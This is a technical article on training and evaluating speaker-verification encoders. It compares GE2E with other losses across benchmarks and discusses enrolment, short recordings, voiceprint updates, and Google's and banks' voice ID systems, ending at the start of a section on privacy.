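GE2E compares each utterance with the centroids of the N − 1 other speakers in the batch. TE2E would need at least one negative tuple for each comparison. Because it alternates between negative and positive tuples, it would also need an equal number of positive ones, for a total of at least $2(N-1)$, or 126 for 64 speakers. This is a minimum because TE2E could build each speaker's centroid from a subset of the utterances. For example, there are 252 ways to choose five utterances out of ten, and each choice makes a different tuple.

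GE2E also reuses computation. Each recording the encoder processes in a batch yields 64 scores, whereas TE2E needs several recordings to produce one.

The measured speed-up was far smaller than 126 times. Wan and colleagues report about 60% less training time for the keyword model, which is 2.5 times as fast, and a speed-up of about three times for free speech. The count of comparisons overstates the benefit for several reasons. When each centroid uses all the available utterances, the 63 positive tuples are the same comparison repeated 63 times. Many of the negative tuples involve voices so different that the encoder learns almost nothing from them. And 126 separate steps would each start from slightly better weights than the last, while a GE2E update computes everything from the same weights and changes them once. The encoder's final accuracy has to be judged from test results, not from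 the number of comparisons.

Readers who check the TE2E formula in the paper will run into a further difficulty. Wan and colleagues print it as

$$L_T = \delta(j,k)\,\sigma(s) + (1 - \delta(j,k))\,(1 - \sigma(s))$$

where $s$ is the scaled similarity and $\delta(j,k)$ is 1 if the test speaker $j$ and the enrolled speaker $k$ are the same person, and 0 otherwise. For a correct match, the expression reduces to $\sigma(s)$, which rises as the match improves. At $s = 3$ it is 0.95 and at $s = -3$ it is 0.05. Training that minimised it would push recordings of the same person apart. The formula only makes sense as a quantity to maximise, or with $\sigma(s)$ and $1 - \sigma(s)$ swapped.

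*Attention-Based Models for Text-Dependent Speaker Verification* (Chowdhury, 2017), a companion paper from Google, gives the same expression and states that it encourages a larger $s$ for a match, which is true only if training maximises the expression. On their project page, Wan and colleagues acknowledge a typo in this equation and another in the original version of the softmax formula. Even with the sign corrected, the expression differs from the loss that Heigold and colleagues published, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct decision. The logarithm keeps the gradient large when the decision is badly wrong. Without it, the corrected expression flattens out in those cases, as does the contrast form of GE2E. The contrast form is the sum of the corrected TE2E losses for one positive tuple and the hardest negative tuple.

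### MultiReader

Google wanted one model for two phrases, "OK Google" and "Hey Google", but had far more recordings of the first. It had about 150 million "OK Google" utterances from 630,000 speakers, taken from anonymised user queries. A specially recorded collection contained both phrases but had only 1.2 million utterances from 18,000 speakers. With speakers drawn at random from the pooled data, an average batch of 64 speakers would include fewer than two from the smaller set. Training on the smaller set alone would risk overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training recordings and does worse on new ones.

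The paper's solution is called MultiReader. At every step the software takes a separate batch from each data source, computes the GE2E loss on each, and adds the losses with a weight for each source:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_k}[L(x)]$$

Here $D_k$ is a data source, $\alpha_k$ is the weight that the developers give it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its recordings. The small source now contributes to every update, however large the other one is. Wan and colleagues compare the large source to a regulariser, a term that developers add to a loss to discourage overfitting. The encoder can't fit the small source too closely, because it also has to perform reasonably well on the large one. Wan and colleagues do not report the weights they used.

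Keeping the batches separate, as MultiReader does, may also help because the encoder then has to tell apart speakers from the same collection. In a mixed batch, it could separate some speakers by recognising which collection a recording came from, perhaps from its background noise.

Wan and colleagues compared MultiReader with simple mixing on 665 speakers, who had on average 4.5 enrolment utterances and 10 test utterances each.

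| Enrolment phrase | Test phrase | EER, mixed data | EER, MultiReader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | OK Google | 1.16% | 0.82% |
| Hey Google | Hey Google | 1.69% | 1.15% |
| Hey Google | OK Google | 3.30% | 2.30% |
| OK Google | Hey Google | 4.47% | 2.99% |

The error rate fell by about 30% in every row. The EER was still two to four times as high when the phrase changed between enrolment and test as when it stayed the same, even though the two phrases share a word.

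The paper does not specify which loss produced these figures. Chowdhury trained a network of the same size with TE2E and MultiReader, and tested it on what seems to be the same set of 665 speakers. Its EER averaged 1.72% over the four combinations, compared with 1.82% for the MultiReader column above. If that column comes from GE2E, the new loss did not improve on TE2E in this test.

Chojnacka and colleagues later used MultiReader to combine data from 46 languages, ranging from 39,000 utterances for Polish to 4.5 million for English. A keyword encoder trained only on the Polish data, which came from about 100 speakers, had an EER of 17.89% on Polish. The 46-language encoder had an EER of 1.03%, and an encoder trained on 12 other languages without any Polish had an EER of 1.01%. The benefit for Polish therefore came from having many speakers of any language, and including the small Polish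 set in every update added nothing measurable. The Polish test had only 25 speakers, so small differences there mean little.

### The 2017 results

For speech with no fixed phrase, Wan and colleagues trained on about 36 million utterances from 18,000 speakers and tested on 1,000 others, who had an average of 6.3 enrolment and 7.2 test utterances each. In the table below, "softmax" means the older method of training a network to identify which training speaker is talking, not the softmax form of GE2E.

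| Training loss | Text-independent EER |
|---|---|
| Softmax over all training speakers | 4.06% |
| TE2E | 4.13% |
| GE2E | 3.55% |

The encoder trained with GE2E made 14% fewer errors than the one trained with TE2E and 13% fewer than the one trained with softmax to identify speakers. TE2E did no better than softmax, so training on the verification task helped here only when the comparisons covered a whole batch.

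The keyword test was much larger, with about 83,000 speakers and a range of recording conditions. Speakers had an average of 7.3 enrolment utterances and 5 test utterances each.

| Encoder | Loss | EER without MultiReader | EER with MultiReader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM layer, 512 cells | TE2E | 3.30% | 2.78% |
| Three LSTM layers, 128 cells each | TE2E | 3.55% | 2.67% |
| Three LSTM layers, 128 cells each | GE2E | 3.10% | 2.38% |

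The last two rows use the same network, so comparing them shows the effect of the loss. Replacing TE2E with GE2E lowered the EER by 13% without MultiReader and by 11% with it. In the keyword system's three-layer network, MultiReader's way of combining the data lowered the EER by about a quarter with either loss, about twice the reduction from changing the loss.

These error rates are high by current standards, but they come from short everyday queries to Google's products and can't be compared with results on other tests. The paper gives no margins of error and does not mention repeated training runs. Nobody outside Google can repeat the experiments, because the recordings are private. According to the project page, much of the training data is based on public collections, which is hard to reconcile with the paper, where the free-speech recordings come from anonymised logs.

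The GE2E loss is easy to reproduce, and developers still use it. *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords Leveraging Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (2026) describes an encoder with about 0.9 million weights, trained first on celebrity videos and then further with GE2E on clips mostly shorter than a second. Embeddings of such short clips vary a lot from one recording to the next, and GE2E makes them more consistent by pulling each towards its speaker's average. Researchers can also compare GE2E with other losses on public recordings, as *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does with seven losses and five encoder set-ups.

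## How GE2E compares with other training losses

Wan and colleagues compared GE2E only with TE2E and ordinary speaker classification, using private recordings. Most comparisons with other losses use the public VoxCeleb recordings, so anyone can train the same network on them repeatedly, changing only the loss.

### Naming speakers or comparing embeddings

Most current systems still learn by naming training speakers, as the first d-vector network did, but with a stricter loss. The final layer holds one vector per training speaker, called a class centre, which training adjusts along with the encoder. The loss uses the cosine between an embedding and every centre, and it subtracts a margin $m$ from the right speaker's cosine:

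$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here $\theta_y$ is the angle between the embedding and the correct speaker's centre, the $\theta_j$ are the angles to the other centres, and $s$ is a fixed scale. This loss is AM-Softmax (additive margin softmax). AAM-Softmax (additive angular margin softmax), also called ArcFace, adds the margin to the angle instead, replacing $\cos\theta_y - m$ with $\cos(\theta_y + m)$.

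Suppose an embedding has a cosine of 0.8 with its own centre and 0.7 with a single rival, and the scale is 30. Without a margin the loss is 0.05, so the network learns little more from this recording. With a margin of 0.2, AM-Softmax lowers the 0.8 to 0.6, which is below the rival, and the loss is 3.05. AAM-Softmax with the same margin lowers it to 0.66, and the loss is 1.35. Both losses stay high until the embedding is clearly closer to its own centre than to the rival. The margin is used only during training, and the verifier then compares embeddings without it.

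The other family, metric learning, compares embeddings with one another and needs no class centres. The triplet loss takes two recordings of one person and one of somebody else, and requires the matching pair to be closer than the non-matching pair by a set margin. The prototypical loss holds back one recording of each speaker in the batch, averages that speaker's other recordings into a centroid, and applies a softmax to the distances between the held-back recordings and the centroids. The angular prototypical loss does the same but replaces distance with GE2E's scaled cosine similarity. GE2E also belongs to this family, and differs from the angular prototypical loss mainly because it tests every recording in the batch instead of one per speaker.

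VoxCeleb2, the usual public training set, has 5,994 speakers, so the class centres add only about 1.2 million weights for an embedding of 192 values. These weights let a margin loss compare each recording with every training speaker at every step, including the closest soundalike, whereas a metric loss can use only the speakers in the batch.

### The 2020 comparison on VoxCeleb

Chung, Huh and colleagues (2020) compared training losses directly in *In defence of metric learning for speaker recognition*, using more than 20,000 GPU-hours. They trained three convolutional networks on VoxCeleb2 with seven losses, and ran each setting three times. The table gives the average EER on the VoxCeleb1 test set for the best setting of each loss.

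| Loss | VGG-M-40 | Thin ResNet-34 | Fast ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no margin | 10.14% | 5.82% | 6.46% |
| AM-Softmax | 4.76% | 2.40% | 2.41% |
| AAM-Softmax | 4.64% | 2.36% | 2.37% |
| Triplet | 4.67% | 2.53% | 2.71% |
| GE2E | 4.40% | 2.52% | 2.37% |
| Prototypical | 4.59% | 2.34% | 2.32% |
| Angular prototypical | 4.29% | 2.21% | 2.22% |

Plain softmax performed far worse on every network. Chung and colleagues conclude that GE2E and the prototypical losses outperform the popular classification losses, but their results support this for GE2E on only one of the three networks. GE2E tied with AAM-Softmax on Fast ResNet-34 and did worse than both margin losses on Thin ResNet-34. The comparison also slightly favours the margin losses because it uses the best test result for each loss, and each margin loss was tried with twelve settings while GE2E was tried with five.

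The margin losses needed that tuning. On Fast ResNet-34, AAM-Softmax with a margin of 0.3 and a scale of 30 ended at 11.35%. When training began with a margin of 0.1 and raised it to 0.3 after 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the EER was 2.37%. GE2E learns its own scale, which leaves mainly the batch to choose, but its results depended heavily on M, the number of recordings per speaker. These are the figures for Fast ResNet-34:

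| M | GE2E | Prototypical | Angular prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.51% | 2.32% | 2.22% |
| 3 | 2.37% | 2.39% | 2.40% |
| 4 | 2.59% | 2.89% | 2.60% |
| 5 | 2.66% | 3.21% | 2.90% |
| 10 | 3.55% | not tested | not tested |

Chung and colleagues see an advantage in how the angular prototypical loss forms centroids. Each centroid averages the same number of recordings, so training can match the test exactly. Under GE2E's leave-one-out rule, the correct speaker's centroid averages one recording fewer than the others.

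This mismatch can't be why GE2E did so badly at M = 10. It is largest at M = 2, where the right speaker's centroid is a single recording and the others average two. At M = 10 the averages are over nine and ten recordings, so the difference hardly matters. The prototypical losses also got worse as M grew, even though their centroids all average the same number of recordings. At M = 5, GE2E had the lowest EER of the three losses on every network.

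A likelier reason is that the training doesn't match the test. VoxCeleb1 trials compare one recording with one other, and Chung and colleagues found that the prototypical losses work best when M matches the test. A network trained against averages of nine recordings gets little training in comparing single ones. Batches with more recordings per speaker also hold fewer speakers, but this seems to matter less. Cutting the batch to a quarter of its size raised the EER of the angular prototypical loss only from 2.21% to 2.37% on Thin ResNet-34.

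Google's users enrol with several recordings, so the M = 10 result doesn't show that Wan and colleagues chose badly by using ten. Heigold and colleagues had got their best results when the number of recordings used in training roughly matched the number that users supply.

Other work from 2020 did not settle which family is better. Coria, Bredin and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Metric Learning Loss Functions for End-To-End Speaker Verification*, compared six losses on a single network, and AAM-Softmax clearly beat the rest, including the triplet loss. They did not test GE2E or the prototypical losses, and their triplet network was still improving when training stopped at 200 hours. *Clova Baseline System for the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2020* (2020) reports that combining a loss from each family, angular prototypical and plain softmax, gave better results than either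 alone.

### The 2026 comparison on newer networks

Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with seven losses and five set-ups, again with three runs each. Two of the networks, ECAPA-TDNN and ReDimNet, are newer convolutional designs. WavLM is a large network that learned general features of speech from unlabelled audio, and Chen and colleagues used it both frozen, with only an added speaker network learning, and fine-tuned. Four of the losses gave these average EERs on VoxCeleb1-O:

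| Set-up | GE2E | Angular prototypical | AM-Softmax | AAM-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ResNet-34 | 2.35% | 2.35% | 2.19% | 2.18% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.59% | 1.47% | 1.62% | 1.47% |
| ReDimNet-B2 | 1.52% | 1.15% | 1.60% | 1.52% |
| WavLM, frozen | 1.36% | 1.42% | 1.25% | 1.26% |
| WavLM, fine-tuned | 1.11% | 1.09% | 1.40% | 1.61% |

GE2E's EER was within 0.2 percentage points of the best loss in four of the five set-ups. The exception was ReDimNet-B2, where its three runs also varied widely. Averaged over the table, the EER was 1.59% for GE2E, 1.50% for the angular prototypical loss and 1.61% for each of the two margin losses. With GE2E, moving from Fast ResNet-34 to the fine-tuned WavLM more than halved the EER, a bigger difference than any between the four losses within a single set-up.

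A poor choice of loss still raised the error rate a lot. With SupCon, the contrastive loss that Masztalski and colleagues used, it ranged from 2.67% to 5.59%. They had reached 2.70% with SupCon on a harder test, using much larger batches, so the set-up may partly explain the higher error rates here.

Both studies include Fast ResNet-34, but the losses ranked differently on it. The angular prototypical loss beat AAM-Softmax by 0.15 points in 2020 and lost to it by 0.17 points in 2026. Chen and colleagues trained for 80 epochs instead of 500 and scored full recordings instead of four-second excerpts. Differences this small are therefore a poor guide to which loss will be better in another system.

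### Scores and how alike two voices sound

Developers of speech synthesisers often use a verifier's cosine score to measure how closely a synthetic voice resembles the voice it imitates, and they tend to choose the verifier with the lowest EER. Chen and colleagues tested whether such a verifier agrees best with human listeners. They used VoxSim, a dataset in which 13 people rated pairs of recordings from 1 to 6 for how similar the speakers sounded. They then computed the rank correlation between each encoder's cosine scores and the average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the scores and ratings put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

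They used only the 16,905 pairs with different speakers. If same-speaker pairs were included, a rule that only distinguished them from different-speaker pairs would reach 0.715 without capturing any finer similarity.

Across the 35 combinations of loss and set-up, EER and agreement with listeners were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Agreement depended much more on the choice of loss. It ranged from 0.395 to 0.499 for the two prototypical losses, from 0.280 to 0.346 for GE2E, and from 0.080 to 0.298 for the classification losses. In every set-up, GE2E fell between the prototypical and classification losses. On ECAPA-TDNN, the angular prototypical loss and AAM-Softmax had the same EER of 1.47%, but agreement was 0.406 for the angular prototypical loss and 0.111 for AAM-Softmax.

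Chen and colleagues link this to the number of directions over which an encoder spreads its speakers. They average each speaker's embeddings, find the variances $\lambda_i$ of these averages along their principal directions, and compute the effective dimensionality:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

By this measure, two directions with equal variance count as 2, while two with variances of 9 and 1 count as 100/82, or about 1.2. Of the 192 directions available in ECAPA-TDNN, AM-Softmax used about 98, GE2E 41 and the angular prototypical loss 33. Using fewer directions was strongly associated with better agreement (rank correlation −0.95). One possible reason is that a margin loss keeps separating speakers who are already distinct, using differences that listeners barely notice.

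To test the link directly, Chen and colleagues retrained the AM-Softmax encoder with only three output values. Its agreement with listeners rose from 0.080 to 0.738, but its EER also rose, from 1.62% to 20.5%. For comparison, people have an EER of 17.7% on VoxSim. An encoder can therefore verify speakers very well even if its scores agree poorly with people's judgements of how similar voices sound. In voice authentication, how convincing an imitation sounds to a person is therefore a poor guide to the score it will get.

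### The leading encoders in 2026

*The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) lists the winning verification systems from 2019 to 2023, all of which used margin losses (AM-Softmax, AAM-Softmax or both). In the track without outside training data, the winner's EER on the 2019 test set fell from 1.42% in 2019 to 0.58% in 2023. The family of losses stayed the same, so most of the gain probably came from better networks, training recipes and scoring. The choice between the two margin losses seems to matter little, since *Build a SRE Challenge System* (2022) found them comparable. Extra penalties for the most similar wrong speakers helped more, especially on hard pairs.

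The lowest published error rates on VoxCeleb1-O now come from very large pretrained networks. Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, started from a network of about 580 million weights, pretrained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech in 143 languages. They fine-tuned it with AAM-Softmax and reached an error rate of 0.14%, or 0.12% after adjusting the scores. A version with 80% of the pretrained network's weights removed still reached 0.18%.

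Small networks perform almost as well. In *ReDimNet2*, Yakovlev and Okhotnikov (2026) report 0.29% with 12.3 million weights, training on VoxCeleb2 alone. They list 0.38% for w2v-BERT 2.0 trained on the same data, but Li and colleagues report 0.18%, so it is unclear which design is better when the training data are equal.

ReDimNet2's loss, SphereFace2, also has class centres and a margin, but it treats each training speaker as a separate yes-or-no question. It may improve on AAM-Softmax. In *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026), switching a w2v-BERT 2.0 verifier from AAM-Softmax to SphereFace2 lowered the development-set EER from 1.47% to 1.07%. Pelecanos and colleagues had similarly found that a yes-or-no loss did at least as well as GE2E's softmax.

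Many training recipes end with large-margin fine-tuning, a short final stage that uses longer recordings and usually a larger margin. When Borodin and colleagues applied such a stage directly to the public ReDimNet2 model, its EER on four-second excerpts fell from 1.60% to 0.44%, compared with 0.35% for their full recipe.

Low EERs on VoxCeleb1-O also hide large weaknesses. In *Kiwano*, Rouvier and Bousquet (2026) trained four recent designs with margin losses on VoxCeleb2. Their EERs were between 0.50% and 0.66% on VoxCeleb1-O, but between 10% and 15% on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese speech from many settings. Error also rises when clips are short. In *FineSpeaker*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AAM-Softmax to train an encoder meant for short clips. With half a second of speech, its EER was 9.1%, compared with 18.6% for ECAPA-TDNN, which had an EER of about 1% on full recordings.

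Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) give a broader ranking in *OpenSVBench*. They tested 18 public encoders, all with cosine scoring, on 11 kinds of difficulty, including short clips, distant microphones, overlapping voices and ageing, and averaged the EERs. The table lists some of their averages beside published VoxCeleb1-O results for the same designs, though the exact versions and training data may differ.

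| Encoder | Weights | VoxCeleb1-O | OpenSVBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | about 586 million | 0.14% | 9.96% |
| ReDimNet2 | 12.3 million | 0.29% | 10.53% |
| SimAM-ResNet100 | 50.2 million | 0.23% | 10.58% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, larger version | 14.7 million | 0.87% | 14.08% |

Even the leading systems had EERs of 26% to 27% when the type of content changed, and 20% to 22% across accents and dialects. A public WavLM verifier averaged 25.16%, worse than a much older x-vector network at 23.35%, so pretraining alone did not guarantee a good result. Another WavLM system, with ECAPA-TDNN on top, has a published EER of 0.38% on VoxCeleb1-O.

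### Where GE2E encoders remain in use

None of the 18 encoders in OpenSVBench is an LSTM like the one Google trained with GE2E. Zhao and colleagues tested the public GE2E encoder and found an EER of 14.75%. Chen and colleagues trained an ECAPA-TDNN network with GE2E and got 1.59% on VoxCeleb1-O. The tests were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the public encoder's high error comes mainly from its old network and training, not from the loss.

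GE2E encoders are still used mostly in products and tools built around them, such as Resemblyzer and, at least until 2021, Google's keyword check. Developers also still choose the loss for very short clips and for tasks other than speaker verification.

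## Enrolling a user and scoring a login attempt

The system enrols a user by averaging the embeddings of their enrolment recordings into a voiceprint. It scores a login attempt by taking the cosine between the new recording's embedding and the voiceprint. How well this score separates the user from impostors depends partly on the number and length of the recordings.

### Why the voiceprint is an average

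A single recording is a risky basis for a voiceprint, because the user may have had a cold or turned away from the microphone. Suppose Anna enrols with three recordings whose embeddings are (0.96, 0.28), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the last made in a noisy street. Their average is about (0.79, 0.16). She later logs in with a recording whose embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and her score is 0.90. If she had enrolled with only the first, second or third recording, her score would have been 0.94, 0.96 or 0.28 respectively. Averaging therefore gives her a slightly lower score than either good recording would alone, but a much higher score than the noisy one would.

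More recordings also raise the true user's scores in general. Suppose that any two of the $n$ enrolment recordings have a cosine of $r$ with each other, and that each has a cosine of $a$ with the login recording. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/n}}$$

The denominator is the length of the voiceprint, which shrinks as $n$ grows because the quirks of individual recordings point in different directions and partly cancel out. The table shows the scores for $a = 0.5$, with made-up values of $r$.

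| Enrolment recordings | Made on different days (r = 0.5) | Made in one sitting (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Most of the gain from averaging enrolment recordings comes from the first few. Recordings from one sitting help less because they share a room and a microphone, and averaging can't remove the effects they have in common. It also can't remove the quirks of the login attempt, which is a single recording.

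An impostor's scores rise by the same factor, but from a lower starting point. With 15 recordings from different days, the score of an impostor with $a = 0.1$ rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and Anna's rises from 0.50 to 0.68, so the gap widens from 0.40 to 0.55. A fixed threshold is therefore harder to pass for a user who enrolled with one recording than for a user who enrolled with 15.

Developers have tried other ways of combining the recordings. *Joint Speaker Encoder and Neural Back-end Model* (2022) reports that averaging the embeddings worked better than joining the recordings into one long clip, whichever encoder was used. A small attention network that learns to combine the enrolment recordings did better than conventional scoring methods. According to *Probabilistic Back-ends for Online Speaker Recognition and Clustering* (2023), averaging had been the best choice for i-vectors scored with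 PLDA, but with newer encoders trained with margin losses, it was less accurate than scoring all the enrolment recordings jointly under a PLDA-type model.

*Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) reports that accuracy did not improve steadily as the number of enrolment recordings grew. One possible explanation it gives is that more recordings add more variation in the user's own voice. But that system's network processes the enrolment and test recordings together, so the result may not apply to systems that score a login by its cosine similarity to an averaged enrolment embedding.

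### Tayebi Arasteh's enrolment tests

Tayebi Arasteh measured how the number of enrolment recordings affected the EER of a GE2E encoder trained on 921 readers of LibriSpeech audiobooks. Each test used randomly drawn recordings from every test speaker, half for enrolment and half as login attempts. The study repeated this 1,000 times for each number of enrolment recordings from 2 to 15 and averaged the EERs.

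| Test set | Speakers | EER with 2 recordings | EER with 15 recordings | Average over 2 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, test | 40 | 3.92% | 2.01% | 2.34% |
| Noisier, test | 33 | 3.59% | 2.35% | 2.44% |
| Clean, development | 40 | 3.21% | 1.81% | 1.97% |

As the number of recordings increased, the error rate on the clean test set roughly halved and was still falling slowly at the end. On the noisier set, it levelled off almost at once. The error rate averaged 2.35% over the thirteen settings after the first, the same as with 15 recordings, so nearly all the improvement came from the first one or two additional recordings.

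The 1,000 draws reduce the effect of which recordings were chosen, but every draw used the same 33 or 40 people. With so few speakers, a handful of similar voices can noticeably change the EER. This may be why, with two recordings, the noisier set had a lower EER than the clean test set.

It is also unclear how many recordings went into each voiceprint. The paper describes separate halves for enrolment and testing, but it also applies GE2E's leave-one-out rule, which separate halves would make unnecessary. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues, 2022), a later study with the same method, explains that a setting of 2 leaves only one enrolment recording. If that was also true in the first study, the steep initial drop shows the effect of going from one enrolment recording to two.

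The first study also compared GE2E with i-vectors, which had EERs of 16.65% to 18.86%. This baseline was probably weak, so the large gap may overstate GE2E's advantage. In 2011, Dehak and colleagues had reached an EER of 1.12% with i-vectors on telephone speech, after applying transformations to remove channel effects. Tayebi Arasteh describes only "simple thresholding" of the scores. The largest of the three i-vector models was the best on the development set and the worst on the clean test set, so the differences between them may well be due to chance.

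In another test, Tayebi Arasteh chose a cosine similarity threshold of 0.42, which made the two error rates equal on the development set, and kept it for the other two sets.

| Test set | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.68% | 4.03% |
| Noisier | 2.89% | 4.43% |

The paper labels the average of the two rates in each row as an EER, although the rates are no longer equal. These averages, 3.85% and 3.66%, are close to the true EERs in the first table, so the threshold carried over well overall. On the noisier set, however, the system refused true users about 1.5 times as often as it accepted impostors. All three sets are recordings of people reading books aloud, and the shift would probably be larger between audiobooks and telephone calls.

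The later study used a similar encoder with 3,849 German speakers, more than half of whom had a speech or voice disorder. Training on more speakers lowered the EER sharply, from 5.19% with 50 people (four-fifths of them used for training) to 1.87% with 500 and 0.90% with 3,000. These rates may be low partly because the groups used different headsets and ranged from small children to the elderly, which makes many pairs of speakers easy to tell apart.

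Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues mainly report results with a single enrolment recording, because using more made little difference. That is consistent with the one-sitting column above, since each participant's clips seem to come from one session.

### Short login recordings

The first study also sorted the recordings by length. On the clean test set, the EER was 6.32% for recordings of four seconds or less and 3.51% for longer ones. The figures were similar on the noisier set, at 5.90% and 3.58%. On the development set the difference was small (3.40% and 3.01%), which is another reason to be cautious about results from 40 speakers.

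Newer encoders have the same weakness at shorter lengths. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on VoxCeleb1-O with five seconds of speech for enrolment and one second for the test, which is close to how people use voice assistants. The EER was about 1% with full recordings for both enrolment and test, and 3.9% to 4.8% in the short test. Including one-second clips in training lowered the short-test EER to 3.4% to 4.0%, and the paper's own method, which trains part of the embedding specifically on short clips, lowered it to 3.3% to 3.7%.

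They also found that large-margin fine-tuning, a common last stage of training, can increase errors on short test recordings. It lowered ECAPA-TDNN's EER from 1.08% to 0.94% on full recordings but raised it from 4.84% to 5.67% on one-second tests. The encoder with the best published score may therefore be the wrong choice for a service whose users say only a word or two.

The drop in accuracy can be much steeper. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), the EER of a WavLM-based verifier rose from 2.4% with three seconds of speech to 18.4% with one second. Training on one-second clips reduced the one-second EER to 10.3%, and a new method reduced it to 8.3%.

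### Storing and updating voiceprints

In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no evidence that each person has a unique and stable vocal pattern, and that a verifier doesn't need one. They trace the word "voiceprint", which suggests a permanent mark like a fingerprint, to Bell Laboratories. During the Second World War, researchers there considered identifying enemy radio operators from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in speech. The researchers already noted in their report that microphones, emotions and disguise all change a spectrogram. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta promoted a simpler method, comparing spectrograms by eye, and reported 99.65% correct identifications. Forensic specialists have since rejected this method.

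A voiceprint in a modern system depends on the encoder as much as on the person. The GE2E loss uses only the angles between embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves these angles unchanged, so training does not favour one orientation over another. Suppose one accurate encoder gives Anna's voice the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and a second, equally accurate encoder gives it (−0.6, 0.8), the same vector turned by 90 degrees. If the operator installs the second encoder but keeps the voiceprint made with the first, Anna's score is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

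Any change to the network, its training data or the audio features makes existing voiceprints unusable. In *Version Control of Speaker Recognition Systems*, Wang and Lopez Moreno (2020) expect updates every few weeks or months, so asking all users to enrol again each time would be impractical. The systems they describe therefore keep the enrolment audio as well as the voiceprint, and run the old recordings through the new encoder. The details depend on where the encoder runs and where the voiceprints are stored.

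| Arrangement | Location of the encoder | Location of the voiceprints | How an update works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | User's device | User's device | The device downloads the new encoder and recomputes the voiceprint immediately |
| Server | Company's servers | Company's database | The company recomputes all voiceprints, at once or gradually |
| Hybrid | Company's servers | User's device | The device checks its version with the server and renews the voiceprint if necessary |

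Running the encoder on the device works without an internet connection, but the encoder has to be small. If voiceprints are stored on a server, the simplest way to update the encoder is to shut the service down and recompute them all, which may take too long if there are many users. Alternatively, the server can label each voiceprint with its encoder version and recompute outdated ones the next time the user speaks, which makes that one response slow. If some servers have the new encoder and others still have the old one, a user's voiceprint may switch back and forth between versions. Wang and Lopez Moreno consider it most elegant to run two encoder versions side by side and store a voiceprint for each, so that the old voiceprint still works while the system computes the new one, but they say this is complicated to build and may not suit small projects.

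The hybrid arrangement addresses the privacy concerns about a central database. After enrolment, the server deletes its copy of the voiceprint. The device then sends the voiceprint, usually encrypted, with each new recording, and the server compares the two. The company can't start an update because it has no access to the voiceprints, so Wang and Lopez Moreno suggest that the device check for a new version once a day, late at night.

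### Google's Voice Match

As Google describes it, Voice Match on Assistant devices closely resembles the hybrid arrangement. According to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*, its servers create a "voice model", which then stays only on the devices where the user has turned the feature on. When someone speaks, the device sends the model to Google for comparison, and Google deletes it immediately afterwards. Up to six people can use Voice Match in one home.

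A newer version of Voice Match works across a person's whole Google account. Google stores the voice models in the account as well as on the devices. The models expire after 12 months without use, but the enrolment recordings do not. Turning Voice Match off for the account deletes both the models and the recordings, though removal from a device can take up to 24 hours and requires the device to be online. Users have to enrol separately in each language they want to use, which makes sense because a bilingual speaker's embeddings shift with the language.

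When a shared speaker matches a user's voice, it gives that user access to what Google calls personal results. Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* lists material from Gmail, Calendar and Photos, and private playlists. The speaker treats a voice that does not match as a guest's. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, guests get no personal results but can still play music, by default from the service of the first person who set up Voice Match. If the owner turns Voice Match off and then turns personal results back on, anyone in the room can get them.

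An older Google help page warned that someone with a similar voice might be able to send an email or view the calendar, but the current version no longer has this warning. Another older page, *Set your payment & delivery info*, lists Voice Match as a way to approve purchases through Assistant, alongside a fingerprint, face or password. It is unclear whether Google still offers this option.

These pages don't give an error rate or a threshold, and they don't identify the encoder. Wan and colleagues described Google's production encoder in 2017, and Chojnacka and colleagues described a similar pair of encoders in 2021, but Google may have replaced them since.

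### Bank voice ID

Even less is public about the voice ID systems that banks use. Banks generally buy them from specialist suppliers, who rarely publish their encoders, training data or losses. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a bank's encoder was trained with GE2E, a margin loss or something else, so results for GE2E encoders apply to banks only by analogy.

Very short recordings have raised the error rate of every encoder discussed above, so they probably do the same for a bank's encoder. The actual error rates and thresholds do not carry over. Ordinary telephone lines also remove the higher frequencies that audiobook and video recordings contain, and a supplier may combine the voice score with other information about the call.

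### What a leaked voiceprint can reveal

A voiceprint contains personal information, even though nobody can play it back like a recording. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, trained small classifiers to predict four traits of celebrities from ECAPA-TDNN embeddings. In the table, "guessing" means answering at random, in proportion to how common each answer is. The last column combines the predictions from hundreds of recordings of the same person.

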